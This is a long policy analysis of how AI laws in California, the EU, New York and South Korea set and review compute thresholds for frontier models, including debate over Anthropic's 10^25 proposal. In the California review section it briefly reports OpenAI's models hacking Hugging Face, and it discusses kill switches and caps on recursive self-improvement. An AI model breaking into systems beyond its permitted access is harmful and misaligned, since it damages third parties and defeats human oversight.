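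The interviewer added that an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a security threat under the bill's parameters. This confuses a computer's speed with the total number of operations performed. A home computer performing ten billion operations a second would need over 300 million years to reach 10^26. The comparison fits the old export limits on fast computers much better, because those were based on speed.

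A serious weakness of the cost test was that it could only raise the threshold. From 2027, a state agency was to set the compute figure and could have lowered it to account for better algorithms. But if the agency had chosen 10^25, a model trained with that much compute would still have been exempt, because it would have cost only about $15 million. At October 2026 chip rental prices, the effective threshold could not have fallen below 6.5 × 10^25, and that minimum would have risen as chips got cheaper. A capable model that an efficient developer trained for $40 million would have been exempt whatever figure the agency chose.

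The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to check on customers who might be training a covered model. It defined such a cluster as one capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed. It did not index this figure, although clusters of that speed were bound to become cheaper and more common.

### Thresholds that follow the largest run

Frontier-relative thresholds appeal to regulators with few staff because they keep the workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028, while the number above 10^25 FLOP would keep growing.

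The US Commerce Department nearly adopted an indexed threshold in January 2025, in an export rule called the AI diffusion framework. Companies would have needed a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the rule exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). A strong enough open model would therefore have raised the threshold for everyone. The reasoning was much the same as for the old limits on computers: a government gains little by restricting something that foreign buyers can already get. The department abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

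A threshold tied to the largest training run would move in jumps, because it depends on one model. If it had been set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run, it would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP when Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and 4.6 × 10^25 after xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. Grok 4 would have raised it to 5 × 10^25 that July, and it would have been the same in September 2026. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have gone from well above the threshold to below it without becoming any safer.

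The company with the largest run could also exempt other developers, by accident or on purpose. Doubling the record to 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.5 billion at recent rental prices and would raise the threshold to 10^26. Going by McCandlish's disclosure, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would then be exempt, including some that advanced the frontier. The formula is based on the assumption that the biggest training runs produce the most capable models, which is now doubtful.

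A more basic objection to a relative threshold is that it rises as the leading models improve, even though a model doesn't become less dangerous when others become more so. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the threshold starts at that figure. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold will be 64 times as high in three years. A small developer could then train a model with the same ability, probably using less compute than the original, without having to test it.

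Defenders of relative thresholds can reply that society adapts. By the time small developers catch up, companies that sell synthetic DNA may be screening their orders, and hospitals may have better tests and drugs. Regulators will also know more about models of that kind. This is reasonable if the defences arrive on time, but the formula would raise the threshold even if they were late. Anthropic (2026) warns in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for legislators, that disease surveillance, stockpiles and similar defences take years to build.

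Lawmakers could limit the damage by capping a relative threshold:

threshold = the smaller of (s × largest run) and a fixed maximum

If the threshold were a tenth of the compute used in the largest run, capped at 10^26, it would be 5 × 10^25 today and would stop rising once the largest run passed 10^27. But the cap is itself a fixed threshold. As algorithms improve, models as dangerous as those that justified the cap will need less compute and fall below it.

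### Could a regulator calculate the index?

The government publishes the GNP figures used in the merger formula, so the merging companies have no say in them. The nearest equivalent for compute is the rental price of chips, which is public but depends on how it is measured. In October 2026, the median advertised price of an H100 was higher than the average price in actual deals, and a threshold based on the advertised price would have been about a fifth lower than one based on the deal price. Lawmakers could settle which to use by naming the price series in the statute.

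Nobody publishes an agreed index of algorithmic efficiency. The gain from a new method depends on the size of the training run, so a single number would overstate progress for small developers or understate it for large ones. Researchers also have to choose which measure of performance to hold constant. Pre-training loss is easy to measure, but models with nearly the same loss, such as GPT-4o and o3, can differ greatly in ability. If researchers use test scores instead, they need tests that stay informative for years, but few tests do.

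A regulator could index the threshold the way statisticians build a price index, which tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Each year it would work out the least compute anyone had used to match a base-year reference model on a set of tests, and lower the threshold in proportion. This would be expensive, because somebody would have to train models or inspect companies' records, and it would depend on the tests staying out of the training data.

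An inaccurate index could still be better than a fixed threshold, which assumes there has been no algorithmic progress, when all the estimates put the rate well above zero. A cautious legislature could use the lowest rate in the table, 1.8-fold a year, which would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^25 after three years. If the true rate was 2.5-fold, the new threshold would still be nearly three times too high, but leaving it at 10^26 would make it almost 16 times too high. The case for adjusting is weaker if the old rates no longer hold for large runs, because then even 1.8 might be too fast.

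Secrecy affects the other inputs. Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share their loss figures. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing information about Anthropic's training compute put the company at a competitive disadvantage, but thought it was worth doing. Other companies may disagree. A regulator can avoid this problem by collecting the figures in confidence, as the European Commission can when developers notify it that they have passed 10^25. Anthropic's framework would give outside evaluators access to a company's models and unredacted reports, but forbid them to disclose details such as a model's size or cost.

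A frontier-relative threshold makes it hard to keep the size of the largest training run confidential. If the law sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest run and the regulator announces 8 × 10^25 FLOP, anyone can work out that somebody has trained a model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and competitors could probably guess who. The regulator could reveal less by moving the threshold only in large steps, for example whenever the record doubles.

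Companies would also find an indexed threshold harder to plan for. A large training run can last nine months. Over that time, a threshold that rises fourfold a year nearly triples, while one that falls 2.5-fold a year halves. A developer that planned a run just below a falling threshold could finish with twice the compute the threshold then allowed. SB 1047 avoided this problem for its cost test by using prices from the start of training. A law could do the same with any index by having the threshold published once a year and holding each run to the figure in force when it began. Developers might then rush to start runs before each new figure, but that seems a minor drawback.

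A falling threshold would eventually become very hard to enforce. If it fell 2.5-fold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would reach about 10^22 in ten years, which ten H100s can perform in just over three weeks. backslashN raises a related worry about Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement. Plan A assumed that governments could safely let companies publish new algorithms because they would be monitoring every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If 10^26 FLOP or less is already enough for a frontier model, there are many more clusters to monitor than the plan allowed for. A legislature that indexed to capability would need to stop lowering the threshold at some minimum and deal with smaller developers through other laws.

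### Is 10^25 too low?

The same choice of purpose underlies a current American dispute. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, it listed the 10^26 threshold among the parts of the law to build on. In June 2026 it proposed a threshold of 10^25 in its Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for the federal government.

The framework applies only to large developers, meaning companies that have developed a model using more than 10^25 FLOP and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A footnote adjusts the $500 million for inflation, but not the $1 billion. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. According to the framework, the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and a capability threshold might then make sense.

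In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, responded on X with a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

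He returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He said the threshold would impose costs that well-funded laboratories could absorb more easily than small firms and independent developers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already answered a similar charge in August. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or spending.

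Sacks's factor of a hundred is plausible for the largest training runs. Grok 4 used about 50 times the proposed threshold, by Epoch AI's estimate, and somebody may have trained a bigger model without disclosing it. But the factor is too high for the most capable models in general, since by McCandlish's account most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the proposed threshold. A threshold of 10^27 would cover no publicly known model.

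Both sides are in effect adjusting the 10^26 in President Biden's order of October 2023, though neither puts it this way. Anthropic is thinking of which models could be dangerous, and its figure is what the capability formula gives by June 2026 if algorithms improved about 2.4-fold a year, which is within the historical estimates. Sacks is thinking of which companies are at the frontier, and his 10^27 is what a threshold based on the largest run would have reached by growing tenfold since late 2023, as the record did.

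Limiting coverage to large developers answers most of his point about small firms. The table applies SB 53 and Anthropic's framework to four invented companies that earn all their revenue from AI.

| Company | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 1.2 × 10^25 | $50 million | $125 million | Not covered | Not covered |
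| Efficient leader | 8 × 10^25 | $5 billion | $8 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Mid-sized developer | 3 × 10^26 | $300 million | $600 million | Transparency and incident reports | Not covered |
| Laboratory with no products | 3 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Transparency and incident reports | Covered |

The start-up has no duties under the framework, even though its largest run is slightly above 10^25, and an independent developer would have none either. The mid-sized developer would have fewer duties than it has under SB 53, because Anthropic's size test applies to every duty and California's applies only to some. For companies like this, the more serious criticism of the framework is that it covers too little.

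However, Sacks was objecting to the draft bill, which may differ from the proposal behind it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, as calling the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. The framework's size test would keep the bill from reaching small firms, so Sacks would have a much better case if the draft dropped or loosened that test.

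He says "eventually", but a fast-growing AI company can reach $500 million in revenue within a few years, and adjusting for inflation hardly delays this. Training a model above 10^25 FLOP already costs only about $15 million, so the compute test will soon exclude very few companies with that much revenue. Whether a company is covered will then depend largely on what counts as revenue from AI. An online retailer that uses AI to recommend products might have billions in AI revenue on a broad reading and none on a narrow one.

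The framework is also unclear about companies that modify other people's models. A software company that fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP may or may not have "developed" a model above the threshold. SB 1047 set separate thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for the fine-tuning alone. Without a similar rule, the framework could cover quite a few large software companies that have never trained a model from scratch. It would still not cover most Silicon Valley companies, because their revenue is far below $500 million.

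Sacks's point about fixed costs holds for companies just above the size threshold, which would spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance than the leaders would. These companies are not struggling start-ups, but the rule would still put them at a disadvantage. Lawmakers could phase in the duties between, say, $500 million and $2 billion.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Liability law needs no compute threshold, so it avoids the problem of drift. But it also applies to small firms, and a start-up that caused a disaster could not pay for the damage. The two approaches are compatible, and the framework would still let people sue developers under state law even if the developers had followed all the federal rules.

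The framework also handles the conflict between cost and capability better than SB 1047 did. That bill applied its money test to the training run, so a cheap model was exempt no matter who made it or what it could do. Anthropic's framework applies the test to the company, so an agency could lower the compute figure as algorithms improved without bringing in small developers, and raise the revenue figure if too many ordinary companies reached it. Small developers with dangerous models would remain exempt, and their number would grow as such models became cheaper to train.

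## How do AI laws review their thresholds, and has review kept pace?

The main AI laws rely on periodic review of their compute thresholds, or on a looser power to change the number when needed, rather than tying it to an index. They differ in who reviews the number, how often, and whether the reviewer can change it or must persuade someone else to.

### The European Union's power to amend

Article 51 of the AI Act sets the 10^25 presumption and requires the Commission to amend the figure when it no longer reflects "the state of the art". The Commission would do so through a delegated act, a measure it writes itself under a power the EU's legislators have given it. Once the Commission adopts one, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the new number becomes law without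 a vote.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, but it sets no such timetable for the compute threshold.

The Commission can also keep the threshold and designate a single model below it. The Act lists what officials should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model it has missed. Suppose a developer distils a large model into a small one that takes 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the small one is good at finding security flaws. The Commission could designate it without covering every other model trained with that much compute.

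Officials have had little time to use these powers. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now demand access to the most advanced models, but its evaluation unit has 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was for 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026.

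On 16 November the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, presented a survey of recent technological developments to the Act's advisory forum. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the survey covered capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, which is much of what a review of the threshold would need. But the Commission does not appear to have changed the 10^25 figure.

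In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act that supporters said would simplify the rules and lighten burdens. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gained time. She objects to excessive demands on high-risk AI systems, which are covered in a different part of the Act from the largest models.

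Another European threshold changed within months. In April 2025 the Commission proposed to treat a model as general-purpose, and so subject to the Act's basic duties, if training took more than 10^22 FLOP. By July, after a consultation, it had raised the figure to 10^23. It could do this easily because the figure is in its own guidelines, which are not binding law, and because no company had yet had to comply with it.

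### Advice to raise the line

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, asked 15 outside experts to study the rules for general-purpose models, and they produced six studies in 2025. One deals with the compute threshold. The others cover related questions, such as when a modified model counts as a new one, how to recognise high-impact capabilities by testing, and whether a model's number of users should count. The studies give the experts' opinions, not the Commission's.

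*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It argues that 10^25 catches too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission would then review the threshold twice a year, based on how many models it covers, how much more capable recent models are, and how far algorithms have improved.

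Their figure fits their own target poorly. Epoch AI knew of only two models above 10^26 in mid-2025 and three in September 2026, well short of ten. The study relied on rapid growth, but its forecasts of the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007.

Anthropic's disclosure makes the advice look worse. If the Commission had followed it, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen outside the presumption of systemic risk, including some that advanced the frontier. The Commission left the threshold unchanged, which kept most of them covered, unless they were trained with less than a tenth of the compute set by California's threshold.

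Erben and colleagues acknowledged that their scheme could fail if companies kept the same pre-trained model and improved it with later training that takes little compute, because capability would then rise while the compute count hardly moved. They saw no sign of this in early 2025, but the jump from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that something like it was already happening, although OpenAI has not said how much compute o3's later training took. Erben and colleagues also warned that algorithms could improve faster than training runs grow, in which case the threshold would have to come down.

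Even then, they would rather leave widely available abilities to other laws and lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower number also brings in old models. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP, for example, would cover Falcon 180B but miss the small Llama 3 model that outperformed it. A regulator could exempt models released before a certain date, but the rule would be more complicated and might still miss efficient new models.

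Erben and colleagues' timetable takes account of how long developers need to plan. The compute used in the largest training runs roughly doubles between two reviews six months apart, so the regulator should set each threshold for where the frontier will be at the end of the period. Because a training run takes two to six months, they also suggest publishing a non-binding range for future thresholds. A company could then see whether a model it plans to start training in the autumn is likely to be covered when training finishes.

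Twice-yearly changes would be hard to fit into the Act's procedure. If the Commission finished a review in January and adopted a new threshold in March, Parliament and the Council could take until September to let it through. By then, the July review would already have produced another. A company starting a training run that summer would have to consider three thresholds: the one in force, the one awaiting approval and the one the Commission had just decided on.

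The study leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, on the grounds that committees that meet occasionally do not build up enough knowledge. It acknowledges that developers would find this less predictable. However, faster assessment would not shorten the objection period.

### California takes away a power

California's three attempts at a frontier AI law gave less and less power to the body reviewing the threshold. Under the vetoed SB 1047, a state agency was to issue regulations every year from 2027 updating the definition of a covered model, subject to a board's approval. If the agency missed its first deadline, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have kept the original definition in force until the agency acted.

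After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), became the basis for SB 53. It called for a way for lawmakers to adapt thresholds over time, including by replacing the measure itself. An early version of SB 53 gave this job to the state's attorney general, who could update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a mid-2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

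According to the committee's analysis of 11 September 2025, legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The analysis lists the change among several made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that were to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, by Winshell (2025), attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

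There was a reasonable argument for this change. Only the attorney general can sue companies for penalties under SB 53, so the earlier version would have let the same official decide whom the law covers and enforce it. Most regulators do both to some extent, but a company might fairly object to a prosecutor who can change a definition and then sue under it. Legislators could have met this objection by giving the power to a different agency, but they kept it themselves.

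Under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the department must report by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to recommend whether and how to update three definitions, and for each the statute states an aim. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to frontier developers with ample resources. The department must take five things into account:

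- similar thresholds elsewhere, with a duty to align with any federal definition as far as this is consistent with the law's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

None of the five concerns how dangerous the models below the threshold are. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, but said that this might need further legislation. So California's threshold is fairly clearly meant to keep up with the frontier. Even for that purpose, McCandlish's account suggests a lower threshold.

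The criteria also favour keeping compute as the measure, because a developer cannot know a model's test scores or perplexity in advance. A developer could better predict whether it would cross a spending threshold, but outsiders would struggle to check a private company's accounts. The department could satisfy the criteria more easily by recommending a compute threshold of, say, 3 × 10^25 FLOP than by recommending any of these alternatives.

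SB 53's definition of a frontier developer affects whistleblower protections as well as safety frameworks and incident reports. If a company's largest model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the company is not a frontier developer, so SB 53 does not protect its employees responsible for safety from retaliation, although other laws might. Lowering the compute threshold would extend the whistleblower protections too.

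### A review that closed before the news

The California Department of Technology invited comments on the three definitions through an online form and said it would consider only those it received before 1 June 2026. That was too early for commenters to discuss OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face in July or Anthropic disclosing its training compute in December. The department can still look at such evidence itself, since the statute requires it to assess recent developments.

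The form was also a poor way to learn about training compute. The department told people not to submit confidential or proprietary information and warned that it might publish every response with the sender's name. A company that had trained a leading model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP could not report that figure on the form without risking its competitors seeing it. A company voluntarily published the most useful fact for this review six months after comments closed.

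California's register of agency reports lists a due date every January until 2039 for *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. In August 2026 it showed no reports filed, but none were overdue. The statute does not require the legislature to vote on the recommendations or reply to them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include the decision about which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

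Newsom acted without waiting for the department. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that he issued an executive order on 18 September, after a series of incidents, and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed. On 18 November the state released a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, prepared it with four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

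According to the governor's press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The recommendations in the release do not include a new compute figure.

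Standards for all AI companies would make the 10^26 line less important, because every company would have some duties whatever the size of its models. But the state could hardly require a student who fine-tunes a small model to do the same testing as OpenAI. Legislators would still have to decide who gets the heavier duties, and they would probably bring back the threshold to do it. A mistake in the number would then matter less, since the developer of a model just below it would still have to meet the basic standards.

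Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The department's first report is due that month, so legislators could consider it alongside the legislation.

*California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 7 December 2026) describes a bill from Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker that would limit the share of computing power the largest laboratories can devote to self-improvement. It would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, so the number covered could not grow over time, although someone would have to decide which five are moving fastest. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter, which would give a state agency the kind of power that legislators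 took out of SB 53.

### Other American laws and South Korea

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to define which models companies had to report, and to update the definition regularly. Until the department acted, the default thresholds were 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold was meant to cover specialised tools that a general one would miss.

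In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that kept 10^26 but raised the minimum connection speed between machines in the test for large computing clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. The revocation also ended the power to update the number, which had come from the order.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The threshold in that version combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. The bill also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, so a developer could not have avoided the law simply by transferring a frontier model's abilities to a smaller one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois has since passed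 a law too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The similarity makes it easier for companies to comply, but each legislature controls its own law. If California lowers its threshold to 3 × 10^25 and another state stays at 10^26, the developer of a model trained with an amount of compute between the two will have duties in California but not in the other state. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* already finds that state and international rules differ more in what they cover than in what they require.

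Congress could settle this with a single definition. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 uses a threshold of 10^26. Anthropic's framework uses 10^25, with a yearly review. If either became law, California's department would have to align its recommendation with the federal figure where consistent with SB 53's purposes, so an outdated federal threshold could delay a correction to California's.

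South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations and adds other conditions. The government can therefore change the number without asking the National Assembly to amend the act.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Who can change it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | When necessary |
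| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, on a department's advice | Advice yearly from January 2027 |
| California's SB 1047 (never in force) | 10^26 | A state agency, with a board's approval | Yearly from January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | The government, by decree | When it chooses |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 | The Commerce Department | Regularly |

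### Power to change, advice or expiry

Letting an agency change the number is the fastest of these arrangements. An agency that notices a problem in March can have a new figure in force within the year, even with the EU's objection period. California's route takes longer. If the department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027 and legislators pass it that autumn, it would normally take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the department stopped accepting comments in June 2026. In that time, algorithms improving 2.5-fold a year would cut the compute needed for a given ability to less than a quarter, and the largest training run, growing fourfold a year, would become nine times as large, so a threshold that was right when comments closed would be badly out of date before it took effect.

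Legislators can argue on democratic grounds for keeping control of the threshold. The number determines which companies face penalties, and voters can remove a legislator more easily than a civil servant. The EU's procedure addresses much of this concern by letting elected politicians block a change without having to pass one. The version of SB 53 that legislators rejected also had some accountability, because California's attorney general is elected.

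Lobbying affects both routes. Officials depend on companies for the facts, as they did when the Commerce Department reviewed its limits on fast computers. Erben and colleagues warn of "strategic disclosure", in which a laboratory chooses what to reveal, and when, to influence a review. Suppose a regulator wants to cover the ten largest models and does not know that one laboratory has trained several enormous ones. If the laboratory announced them just before the review, it could push the threshold up and free its smaller models from the rules. McCandlish's disclosure could influence a review in the other direction, although a regulator with the power to inspect records could check it.

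The number of people who understand the subject is also small, so whoever reviews a threshold will often be consulting former colleagues. Since working on the Carnegie report with Singer and Ziosi, one co-author has moved to Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI. These moves are not evidence that any of them gave slanted advice.

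When the department can only recommend a change, companies have two chances to stop it. They can try to persuade the department, and if that fails, they need only persuade enough legislators to leave the law alone. Hacker described this advantage that those blocking a change have over those seeking one. The history of SB 53 suggests that the companies would be good at blocking changes.

Automatic expiry is meant to remove this advantage by forcing legislators to review the threshold. For example, a law could provide that its 10^26 threshold lapses on 1 January 2029 unless legislators renew or replace it. In choosing what happens after a lapse, drafters also choose which side has to persuade legislators to act. If the law would then cover nobody, companies that dislike it only have to prevent a vote. If the threshold would instead drop to 10^25, the same companies will press for a decision,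 and those who want wider coverage will be tempted to delay.

None of the rules in the table sets an expiry date for its threshold. In the EU, the Commission's power to amend the threshold can expire. It lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. If either did, 10^25 would stay in the law and the Commission could no longer change it.

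### Has a review moved a number in time?

No review appears to have changed a compute threshold in force yet. The laws are young, so this is only weak evidence that review has fallen behind. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Commission has been able to enforce its rules only since August of that year. But EU negotiators had settled on 10^25 by December 2023, and that threshold has not changed in three years, while the largest training runs grew tenfold over roughly the same period.

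Whether the European figure is overdue for a change depends on its purpose. It is now too low to pick out only the most advanced models, but it still works as a filter for models that deserve a closer look, and the Commission can add or release individual models. California's figure is harder to defend. Under the statute, it should apply to models at the frontier, but by McCandlish's account it had stopped applying to some of them within its first year. The first scheduled review will come after that failure, and any new number will probably come a year after the review.

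Reviews prompted by events have moved faster than scheduled ones. Newsom's order led to a full set of recommendations in two months, while the department's review had already been open to comments for months before the hack that prompted the order. Politicians paid attention because something had gone wrong in public, but they get no such prompt when a threshold quietly misses more models each year.

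The numbers that did change were all raised before anyone had to comply with them. The Commission raised its guideline figure from 10^22 to 10^23, California's legislators raised the revenue threshold fivefold, and the US Commerce Department tripled the connection speed in its proposed rule. Each increase meant the rule would cover fewer models, companies or clusters. The experts who advised the Commission also wanted it to raise the main European threshold.

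There may have been good reasons for each. A threshold of 10^22, for example, would have caught many small models that nobody considered dangerous. But as algorithms improve, thresholds need to fall, at least where the purpose is to catch dangerous models. Lowering a threshold is politically harder because the companies it would newly cover know they would be affected and can hire lobbyists, and most of the people it would protect don't know it exists.
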